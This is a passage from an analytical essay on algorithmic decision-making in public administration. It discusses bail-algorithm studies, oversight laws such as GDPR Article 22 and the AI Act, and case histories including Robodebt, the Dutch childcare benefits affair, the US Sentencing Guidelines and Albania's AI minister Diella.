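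Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have done at the same release rate. On average, their decisions increased misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15 per cent. An estimated 69 per cent did worse than random selection would have, though the margin of error is wide. Angelova and colleagues also calculate that releasing everybody would have lowered the misconduct rate among released defendants from 15.9 per cent to 14.7, which would mean that the judges had jailed people who were less risky than those they released. But this difference is barely larger than its standard error, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison with the algorithm.

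The other 10 per cent of judges did better than the algorithm. They were no more experienced than their colleagues, did not differ noticeably in politics or background, and overrode the algorithm about as often. Judges who had had a career in law enforcement were less likely to be in the better group, and no other characteristic predicted performance. Both groups used the facts available to the algorithm in much the same way.

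Before deciding, each judge read a report that included details the algorithm ignored, and the weaker and better judges used those details differently. The weaker judges were more likely to jail defendants who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact did much to predict misconduct. They were also more lenient towards defendants whom court staff had flagged as a threat to others, which did predict misconduct. They set money bail more often, without information about what defendants could afford. The better judges more often released people on conditions such as supervision or treatment for addiction. In a survey, the weaker judges gave more importance to demographic factors such as race, and the better ones to mental health, addiction and money.

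The weaker judges also reacted to cases unrelated to the defendant in front of them. After they heard a case in which somebody on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, their release rate for other defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points. The effect disappeared within a few shifts. The better judges showed no such reaction.

The two groups are less distinct than "better" and "weaker" suggest. The researchers put a judge in the better group unless there was at least a 90 per cent probability that she did worse than the algorithm, so that group probably includes some judges who did worse. On average, however, the better group reduced misconduct.

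A judge's record in the first half of her cases predicted her record in the second half fairly well, so a court could in principle let only its best judges override. But it would struggle to identify them, because even 600 or so cases per judge were usually too few to measure one person's skill reliably. The hardship officer might need years to build such a record, and the council would learn little from it unless it also found out what happened to the people she refused.

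The result is also weaker evidence about human judgement in general than the headline figure suggests. These judges usually decided before the hearing, from a written report, without having spoken to the defendant. The hearing took place by video and generally lasted less than five minutes. They therefore had little chance of noticing an unusual fact, such as a broken leg, that a rule would miss. By contrast, the tax inspectors in Senegal, who found more evasion than a risk score did, knew the local firms.

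### Managers who hire against the test

Private employers have had a similar experience. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that adopted a job test for low-skilled service work and let managers overrule it. An earlier version of the paper reports that the firms introduced the test at 131 locations at different times, and that workers hired with it stayed about 15 per cent longer.

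The selective labels problem applies here too, since nobody knows how long the rejected applicants would have stayed. Hoffman and colleagues therefore compared managers who faced similar pools of applicants. Those who more often hired against the test's recommendations hired worse workers on average. If managers had mostly been acting on useful knowledge, they should have hired better workers. The researchers conclude that managers often overrule the test because they are biased or mistaken.

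Length of service is an imperfect measure of a good hire, since a manager might prefer someone lively who leaves after a year to someone dull who stays for three. But turnover is expensive in this kind of work, and a manager who disregards it may be putting his own preferences ahead of the firm's.

Experts' overrides can be good or bad, even within the same profession. Angelova and colleagues cite research showing that doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other patients do, perhaps because they know when a guideline does not apply. They also cite a study of patients with an irregular heartbeat, in which most departures from the guidelines had no measurable justification.

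### Following the machine for one's own sake

Poor overrides suggest that officials should defer to the algorithm more, but officials may also defer for bad reasons. One is automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a computer's advice and so miss its mistakes. The Dutch civil servants who relied on incomplete expert systems showed something like it.

The other reason is self-protection. The economist Albright studied bail decisions made with and without an algorithmic recommendation. A lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in marginal cases. McKay explains in *Who decides?* (2025) that decisions changed even where the algorithm's prediction of risk had not, so the judges were responding to more than new information. Albright suggests that the recommendation made mistakes less damaging to the judge, who could point out that the system had advised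 release if a released defendant committed a crime.

Elections seem to have a similar effect in the opposite direction. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing a competitive election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote. Their compliance returned to normal afterwards, and misconduct changed little. The judges appear to have detained extra people mainly for their own benefit, but anyone measuring only how often they followed the algorithm would have thought their decisions were improving.

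This makes it harder to detect moral hazard from override rates. If the council's officer stopped overriding its software, she might have learned to trust a good system, or she might equally have realised that nobody would blame her for a refusal the software had recommended.

### Whether a human check protects anyone

Many laws rely on a person to catch an algorithm's errors. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world. Some restrict decisions made without human involvement. Canada's federal government requires a person to make the final decision when an agency uses a high-risk system. Washington State requires "meaningful human review" of high-impact decisions based on facial recognition.

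Green argues that such policies have two flaws. First, most research suggests that people cannot reliably do what the policies require. They follow bad advice, override good advice, and seldom know which they are doing. Second, the policies therefore give false reassurance. An agency can adopt a faulty system on the grounds that a person will check it, then blame that person when the system causes harm.

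He proposes that agencies should have to justify an algorithm in writing before they use it, with evidence that any human check works in practice. The public would then have to review and approve the justification. This would move scrutiny from individual cases to the decision to adopt the system, when the designer's choices can still be changed. It would have helped in the bail court, which apparently let judges override for years before anybody measured the results. But public approval offers less protection to people whom the public dislikes. Voters who reward judges for jailing more defendants might also approve an algorithm that has the same effect.

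Green's evidence is mostly about accuracy. The moral arguments for having a human who can answer for a decision do not depend on that person making fewer mistakes, but they do depend on her actually making the decision. Neither the moral arguments nor the practical one supports having an official approve 200 refusals an hour.

### What European law requires

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people some protection against decisions that software makes alone and that significantly affect them. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, describes it as a general ban with exceptions, for example when the automated decision is necessary for a contract or the person has explicitly consented. In those two cases, the person can ask for human intervention and contest the result.

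The ban covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so an agency may try to escape it by having an official sign off on each decision. Green worries about this kind of loophole. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed the loophole in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score.

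The European Commission has proposed loosening Article 22 as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that the proposal would abandon the model of a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's later article, *The Digital Omnibus*, reports that a draft compromise among member states had dropped this change. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026) and will next negotiate with the other EU institutions (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). The GDPR changes were still only a proposal in mid-November (Turki, *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*, 2026), so the existing Article 22 continues to apply.

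Article 14 of the EU's AI Act goes further by requiring developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers should be able to understand a system's limits, disregard its output and stop it, and the article mentions automation bias. However, the duty does not yet apply. Pinsent Masons' *Rules on ‘high-risk’ AI to be delayed under EU ‘omnibus’ deal* lists human oversight among the obligations that lawmakers agreed to postpone. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* made the delay law in July 2026, partly because technical standards were late. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in areas such as employment and access to essential services, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. The original dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027.

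The two laws would treat the hardship fund differently. Article 22 could cover even a simple table of payments if software applied it and no person was involved. The AI Act would probably cover a trained model that assessed claims but not the table, since it excludes software that only carries out rules people have written.

Neither law can make an overseer good at the job. Telling officials about automation bias does not show them how to recognise a wrong recommendation, and the bail judges, who had been trained on the scoring system, mostly overrode it badly. The right to contest a decision looks more promising than routine approval, because a claimant who appeals can supply a fact the software did not have, while a judge working from the same short report as the algorithm has little to add. The grandmother, for example, could explain that her grandchildren had moved in the week before.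 The right would do less for people who do not know they can appeal or are too ill or busy to try, so the council would need to tell every refused claimant which facts the software had used.

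## Case histories of systems built to limit discretion

The right to contest a decision is useful only if people can find the evidence they need and the agency takes notice when it loses. Australia's Robodebt scheme often failed on both counts. Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits affair began with distrust of claimants, while reformers in the United States and Albania distrusted judges and officials.

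### Robodebt

Australians on unemployment and student benefits had to report their earnings every fortnight, and the benefit fell as earnings rose. People who under-reported could collect too much. The benefits agency had long compared these reports with tax records, but before demanding money back, an officer would normally look into a discrepancy, for example by asking the employer for payslips. The government wanted to check far more people and expected to save more than a billion Australian dollars. According to the agency, now called Services Australia, the new scheme began as a pilot in early 2015 and went through several versions until late 2019.

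The tax records often gave only an annual total, so the software spread it evenly over all 26 fortnights. The software then based the debt on the difference between this average and the income people had reported while on benefit, according to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*.

Suppose a student lives on a benefit of A$500 a fortnight from July to December, when she earns nothing and reports no income. In January she starts a job that pays A$2,000 a fortnight and stops claiming. By the end of the tax year in June she has earned A$26,000. For simplicity, suppose the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight.

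| July to December, per fortnight | What happened | What the average implied |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Correct benefit | A$500 | A$50 |
| Overpayment | A$0 | A$450 |

Over 13 fortnights, the false debt comes to A$5,850, although she reported everything correctly. An officer who phoned her employer would have quickly learned that she started in January. But from 2016, the software sent letters and calculated debts with little or no checking by staff. The student had to explain the discrepancy herself, perhaps with payslips from several years earlier. If she did not, the debt was still based on her average income.

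Income averaging works for someone who earns the same amount all year. The social policy researcher Peter Whiteford points out in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that steady earnings are unlikely for people without standard full-time hours, particularly for students, because the academic and tax years do not coincide. These were the people most likely to be on benefits. Whiteford had noticed the possible error in 2017, but thought the government could not really be making it.

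Robodebt wrongly accused hundreds of thousands of people of owing money. Some went without food, and some died by suicide, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in July 2023, found that the government persisted with the scheme for three years after heavy public criticism in 2016. It also found that the scheme broke the law by not complying with the Social Security Act's provisions for calculating income, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commision Overview of Final Report* (2024).

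Government lawyers warned officials in 2014 that averaging was not consistent with the Act, but the proposal that went to Cabinet the next year said no change in the law was needed. In 2017 Colleen Taylor, an experienced compliance officer, told the head of her department that the software was producing false debts. Claimants also won cases. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes numerous decisions against averaging by the lower tier of the appeals tribunal, which did not publish its decisions. The department could have appealed to the upper tier, whose decisions were published, but it accepted its losses in individual cases and went on averaging for everyone else.

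The government stopped raising debts solely from averages in November 2019 and cancelled the averaged debts in 2020. In 2021 a judge approved the first class action settlement and found that the government had wrongly collected about A$751 million from some 381,000 people. That settlement did not take account of the Royal Commission's later findings, and in June 2026 a court approved a further A$475 million for about 125,000 claimants, an average of A$3,800 each. SBS News puts the total cost to the government at over A$2.4 billion. In September 2026 parliament passed a bill to protect the new payments (OPAX, *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026*, 2026). Victims will not pay tax on the money or lose benefits because of it, according to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*.

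Comparing tax records with reported earnings had helped officers find genuine overpayments, so the original suspicion had some basis. The harm came from treating a discrepancy as proof. The philosopher Malpas, in *The necessity of judgment*, sees schemes like Robodebt as reflecting a wish to increase control while relying less on human judgement. But senior people in government still used a great deal of judgement when they chose the formula, decided what to tell Cabinet about the law, and decided which tribunal rulings to leave unchallenged. They needed no bribe to do this, because they had promised savings and stopping would have meant admitting that the savings did not exist.

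### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax authority pays parents an allowance towards childcare in advance, based on what they expect to earn and spend. In 2013 the public learned that gangs had registered Bulgarians at Dutch addresses to collect allowances, and politicians demanded stricter checks. Officials were especially suspicious of parents who used certain childminding agencies, because they thought some agencies helped parents claim for care the parents had not fully paid for.

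From that year, software gave applications a risk score and sent the riskiest to officials for a manual check. *Xenophobic Machines* (Amnesty International, 2021) describes a model that was trained on past applications and included among its inputs whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The software did not show officials why an application had scored highly. They knew that a parent was under suspicion but not what to look for, which made it harder to check the application fairly.

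When officials found a fault, the authority usually reclaimed the whole year's allowance. Suppose a year of childcare costs 10,000 euros. The allowance covers 9,000 and a mother must pay the other 1,000, but she has proof of paying only 800. The authority would demand all 9,000 euros back. If it had instead paid 90 per cent of the 9,800 euros she could account for, she would have owed 180.

Officials maintained that the law gave them no choice, and for years the Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, agreed. In October 2019 the court ruled instead that the same law allowed the authority to reclaim an amount in proportion to the fault. The rule that officials had treated as fixed therefore came partly from interpretation. Parliament was also partly responsible, because it had passed a severe law and added a general hardship exception only in 2020.

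Officials thought they could not reduce a debt, but they could make a family's position worse. They stopped payments to parents at a suspect agency before establishing what each parent had done. In the best-known case, about 300 families who used an agency in Eindhoven lost their allowance. Officials could also label a parent's mistake deliberate or grossly negligent, which normally meant she could not get an affordable repayment plan. A mother who owed 9,000 euros for a missing receipt might then have to repay the full amount at once. In 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the authority, advised that it had acted wrongly in the Eindhoven case and should compensate the parents, but her superiors did not follow the advice.

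*Unprecedented Injustice* (2020), the report of a Dutch parliamentary inquiry, blamed ministers, parliament and the administrative courts as well as the tax authority. The government resigned in January 2021. Tens of thousands of parents have since qualified for compensation, usually at least 30,000 euros each. The data protection authority fined the tax authority 2.75 million euros for unlawful and discriminatory handling of applicants' nationality.

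The algorithm was biased, as people often point out, but the Eindhoven investigation began with officials' suspicions about the agency, and a high score would have done much less damage without the recovery rule. Without that rule, a parent whom the software wrongly selected might have spent an afternoon looking for receipts and repaid 180 euros. The payment system supported several hundred thousand families a year, most of whom had no serious dispute with it. If it had treated small faults as small, the advance payments might have remained a convenience for nearly everyone.

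In this case, the model's designers held only part of the discretion. They decided who looked suspicious, while senior officials and judges decided how severe the law was. The officials who handled the files could still do harm, but believed they had little power to show mercy.

### The US federal Sentencing Guidelines

American reformers in the 1970s distrusted judges. A federal judge could choose almost any sentence up to the legal maximum, did not have to explain it, and seldom faced a review of its length. Marvin Frankel, a federal judge, complained in *Criminal Sentences* (1973) that this power was almost wholly unchecked. In *The Second Circuit Sentencing Study*, Partridge and Eldridge (1974) asked 50 judges to sentence the same defendants on paper. The sentences for one extortionist ranged from three years in prison to twenty years and a $65,000 fine.

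Such figures could not show how much of the variation came from prejudice, honest disagreement or temperament, but Congress could restrict it without knowing the causes. A law of 1984 created a commission to write sentencing guidelines, which took effect in November 1987. The guidelines use a grid that ranks the seriousness of the offence from 1 to 43 on one side and sorts criminal records into six categories on the other. For a first offender at level 20, for example, the recommended range is 33 to 41 months. The guidelines set narrow bounds on judges' discretion by requiring them to stay within the range unless the case had a feature that the commission had not adequately considered.

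The guidelines partly achieved their purpose, but they reduced disparity between judges by less than one might expect from such a detailed grid. *Measuring Interjudge Sentencing Disparity* (Anderson, Kling and Stith, 1999) compared judges in the same court, where chance largely determined which judge got each case. Before the guidelines, the average sentences of two typical judges differed by about 17 per cent, or 4.9 months. Between 1988 and 1993, the difference was about 11 per cent, or 3.9 months.

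In 2005 the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Booker* that the mandatory federal sentencing guidelines violated the right to a jury trial, because judges were raising sentences based on facts no jury had found. Judges have since had to consult the guidelines but not obey them. In *Have Interjudge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime?* (2014), Crystal Yang examined nearly 400,000 defendants and found that differences between judges had doubled after the ruling. Judges who had never sentenced under the mandatory system were more likely to depart from the guidelines. Because disparity had also fallen when the rules were tightened, it is more likely that the rules caused both changes.

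These studies measure differences between judges, but a defendant's place in the grid also depends heavily on prosecutors. Suppose the first offender at level 20 sold drugs with a gun in his pocket. If the prosecutor adds a gun charge and proves it, the law adds at least five years to his sentence. If the prosecutor leaves it out in return for a guilty plea, the defendant may serve about three years instead of eight. Prosecutors made such choices before 1987 too, but a judge who disagreed had more freedom to adjust the sentence, at least where Congress had not set a minimum.

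In *Plea Negotiations under the Federal Sentencing Guidelines*, Schulhofer and Nagel (1997) estimated that lawyers used this power to evade the guidelines in 20 to 35 per cent of cases that ended in a guilty plea, often because they thought the prescribed sentence was too harsh for a sympathetic defendant. The New York district attorney who undercharged addicts was lenient in a similar way.

Prosecutors' choices can also cause unequal treatment. *Racial Disparity in Federal Criminal Sentences* (Rehavi and Starr, 2014) followed cases from arrest to sentence and found that Black defendants received sentences almost 10 per cent longer than comparable white defendants arrested for the same crimes. Most of the gap came from the prosecutors' initial charges, especially charges that carried a mandatory minimum. Comparing only the sentences judges gave for the same conviction would have missed this.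 However, the study doesn't show how much power the guidelines gave prosecutors, because it covers years after *Booker* and because Congress, not the commission, wrote the mandatory minimums.

The grid also applied its designers' mistakes consistently. Following a 1986 law, the commission treated a gram of crack cocaine like 100 grams of powder cocaine. Most federal defendants in crack cases were black. In 1995 the commission asked Congress to accept equal treatment of the two drugs, but Congress refused, and a judge who thought the ratio absurd could do little about it. Congress reduced the ratio to 18 to 1 in 2010.

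Limiting judges' discretion made sentences more consistent from one judge to another, but gave more weight to decisions that prosecutors made in private negotiations. If the aim was to stop officials from acting on motives that nobody can check, it is doubtful that shifting power away from judges, who sentence people in open court, was an improvement. The guidelines did make judges' decisions easier to check, because the commission collects a record of nearly every federal sentence, but there is no comparable record of the charges that prosecutors considered and dropped.

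### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025 the Albanian prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as a member of his cabinet. The government distrusted its own officials. Albania hopes to join the European Union by 2030 but must reduce corruption first, and public contracts had been a notorious source of it. Koha's *Shqipëria krijoi Diellën për ta luftuar korrupsionin* reports that Rama described Albania as "a country of cousins", where it is hard to be completely fair.

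Rama promised that the system would manage and award all public contracts, and that tenders would be "100% free of corruption". MercoPress' *Albania appoints AI minister to handle tenders* (2025) describes the aim as removing people from the bidding process, which is close to the strong reading of removing moral hazard. At the time, the government gave no details of any human oversight, according to Reuters' *Albania appoints AI bot as minister to tackle corruption*. A week later, parliament watched a three-minute speech in which the avatar said it had no personal ambition or interests. Opposition members banged on their desks. Semini (2025), in *Albania's AI-generated minister addresses parliament*, reports that they suspected the system was a way to hide graft but did not explain how it would do so.

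The system had started in January 2025 as a chatbot on e-Albania, the government's website for public services, where it helps people find and apply for documents. This is still better documented than its other work, and it seems to have been useful. Jakes, in *Diella's creators accused of corruption, Rama refuses to talk about Balluku's arrest*, credits online applications with ending an old system of bribes for documents and appointments. Clerks cannot sell appointments they no longer hand out, and issuing a certificate seldom needs much judgement.

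No published evidence shows that Albania's AI system has awarded any contracts, so whether it can do so honestly is still untested. In January 2026 the government expected the system to begin summarising bids soon. The following month, Shehu (2026) found in *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* that it was technically still a chatbot, and an Albanian IT expert knew of no public evidence that it could make decisions by itself. By August, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026), Rama was saying that it would eventually help to monitor purchases and evaluate tenders, but the government had still not fully explained how.

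Even a perfect evaluator would deal with only part of the problem. Open Government Partnership's *IRM Results Report*, a review of Albania's reforms from 2023 to 2025, found that officials still drafted the technical specifications and evaluated the bids outside the automated parts of the procurement system, which in its view left room for favouritism. About a quarter of contracts attracted only one bidder. If an official writes a specification that only a relative's firm can meet, software that applies the specification correctly will still choose that firm.

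Albania also moved complaints about tenders online, a less celebrated reform that may have done more good. The change made complaints cheaper and easier to follow. In 2023 the commission that handles them received 886 complaints, up from 782 the year before, accepted 464 in full or in part, and took an average of ten days to decide. Rival bidders know the market and have a motive to look for abuse, so helping them complain is a promising remedy. But the fee is a percentage of the contract's value, and civil society groups told Open Government Partnership that it often makes an appeal unaffordable.

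The National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI), which developed the chatbot with Microsoft and oversees it, soon came under suspicion too. The Swiss journalist Nicole Anliker points out that the agency reports directly to the prime minister. In December 2025 a special anti-corruption court placed senior AKSHI officials, including the director and her deputy, under house arrest. Tirana Times also reports unusually high profits among firms that had won contracts from the agency.

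Most of the detail comes from a report by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project (OCCRP), a network of investigative journalists, which IntelliNews summarised in August 2026. Prosecutors accuse senior officials of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for kickbacks, including cash hidden in wine boxes. Authorities have ordered the seizure of more than 40 million euros in property, vehicles and money. Prosecutors also suspect that someone kidnapped a technology entrepreneur in 2025 and threatened to kill him unless he withdrew appeals against more than a dozen AKSHI tenders.

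These are allegations. When OCCRP reported them, the officials faced preliminary charges but had not been indicted, and Diella's development was not among the suspect tenders. The agency was still under investigation in September, a year after Diella's appointment, according to ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026). Nothing published so far suggests that anyone tampered with the chatbot.

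If the allegations are true, though, they show how an automated evaluator could fail even if its software works correctly. A bidder who fears for his life will not bid or appeal, no matter who or what scores the tenders. AKSHI is also leading the design of the new national procurement system, including its tools for detecting suspicious tenders, so the agency's leaders would decide what counts as suspicious. The government could reduce this risk by giving the design to a body that awards no contracts and by letting outsiders test the system.

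Human investigators uncovered the suspected scheme. Albania set up its special prosecution unit in 2019, and the unit has also pursued a former president and a deputy prime minister. Andi Hoxhaj, a specialist in Balkan law whom Jakes interviewed, says the government has not interfered in the AKSHI case. Prosecutors have wide discretion, and corrupt ones would be dangerous, but their work is the kind of check between officials that Madison had in mind.

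### Why there is no failure rate

Case histories can draw on very detailed records. The Robodebt inquiry obtained more than 958,000 government documents and heard 115 witnesses over 303 hours, according to Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). It found that lawyers had warned against averaging and that the department did not appeal when it lost in the tribunal, which statistics on the number of debts could not have shown. A council can use such details to inspect its own system, for example by asking who would find out if claimants kept winning the same appeal.

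Like the sociologists' case studies, though, these histories don't show how often such systems fail. Robodebt and the Dutch affair are famous because they were disasters. Journalists and inquiries would have produced much the same accounts whether two such schemes had failed out of twenty or out of two thousand.

Case histories probably also bias the comparison with human discretion against automation. When software makes the same mistake 400,000 times, the victims can find one another, hire lawyers and bring down a government, whereas claimants whom an officer refuses one at a time out of spite may each think they were unlucky. But some automated errors stay hidden too. A badly chosen threshold can exclude people who never learn that they should have qualified, as could happen with the council's definition of an urgent bill.

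The Sentencing Guidelines suffer less from this problem, because researchers compared large numbers of ordinary sentences before and after the rules changed. But they are still only one reform in one country, and only its better-documented half. Diella attracted attention because it was new, long before anyone could tell whether it worked.

To estimate a failure rate, researchers would need a list of systems drawn up before anyone knew how well they worked. Public registers of government algorithms, such as the one the Netherlands opened in 2022, could be a starting point if agencies also register the systems that might embarrass them. Researchers could then follow every listed system for several years, along with similar offices where people still made the decisions. They would need to check a random sample of decisions in both groups, including decisions about people who never complained.
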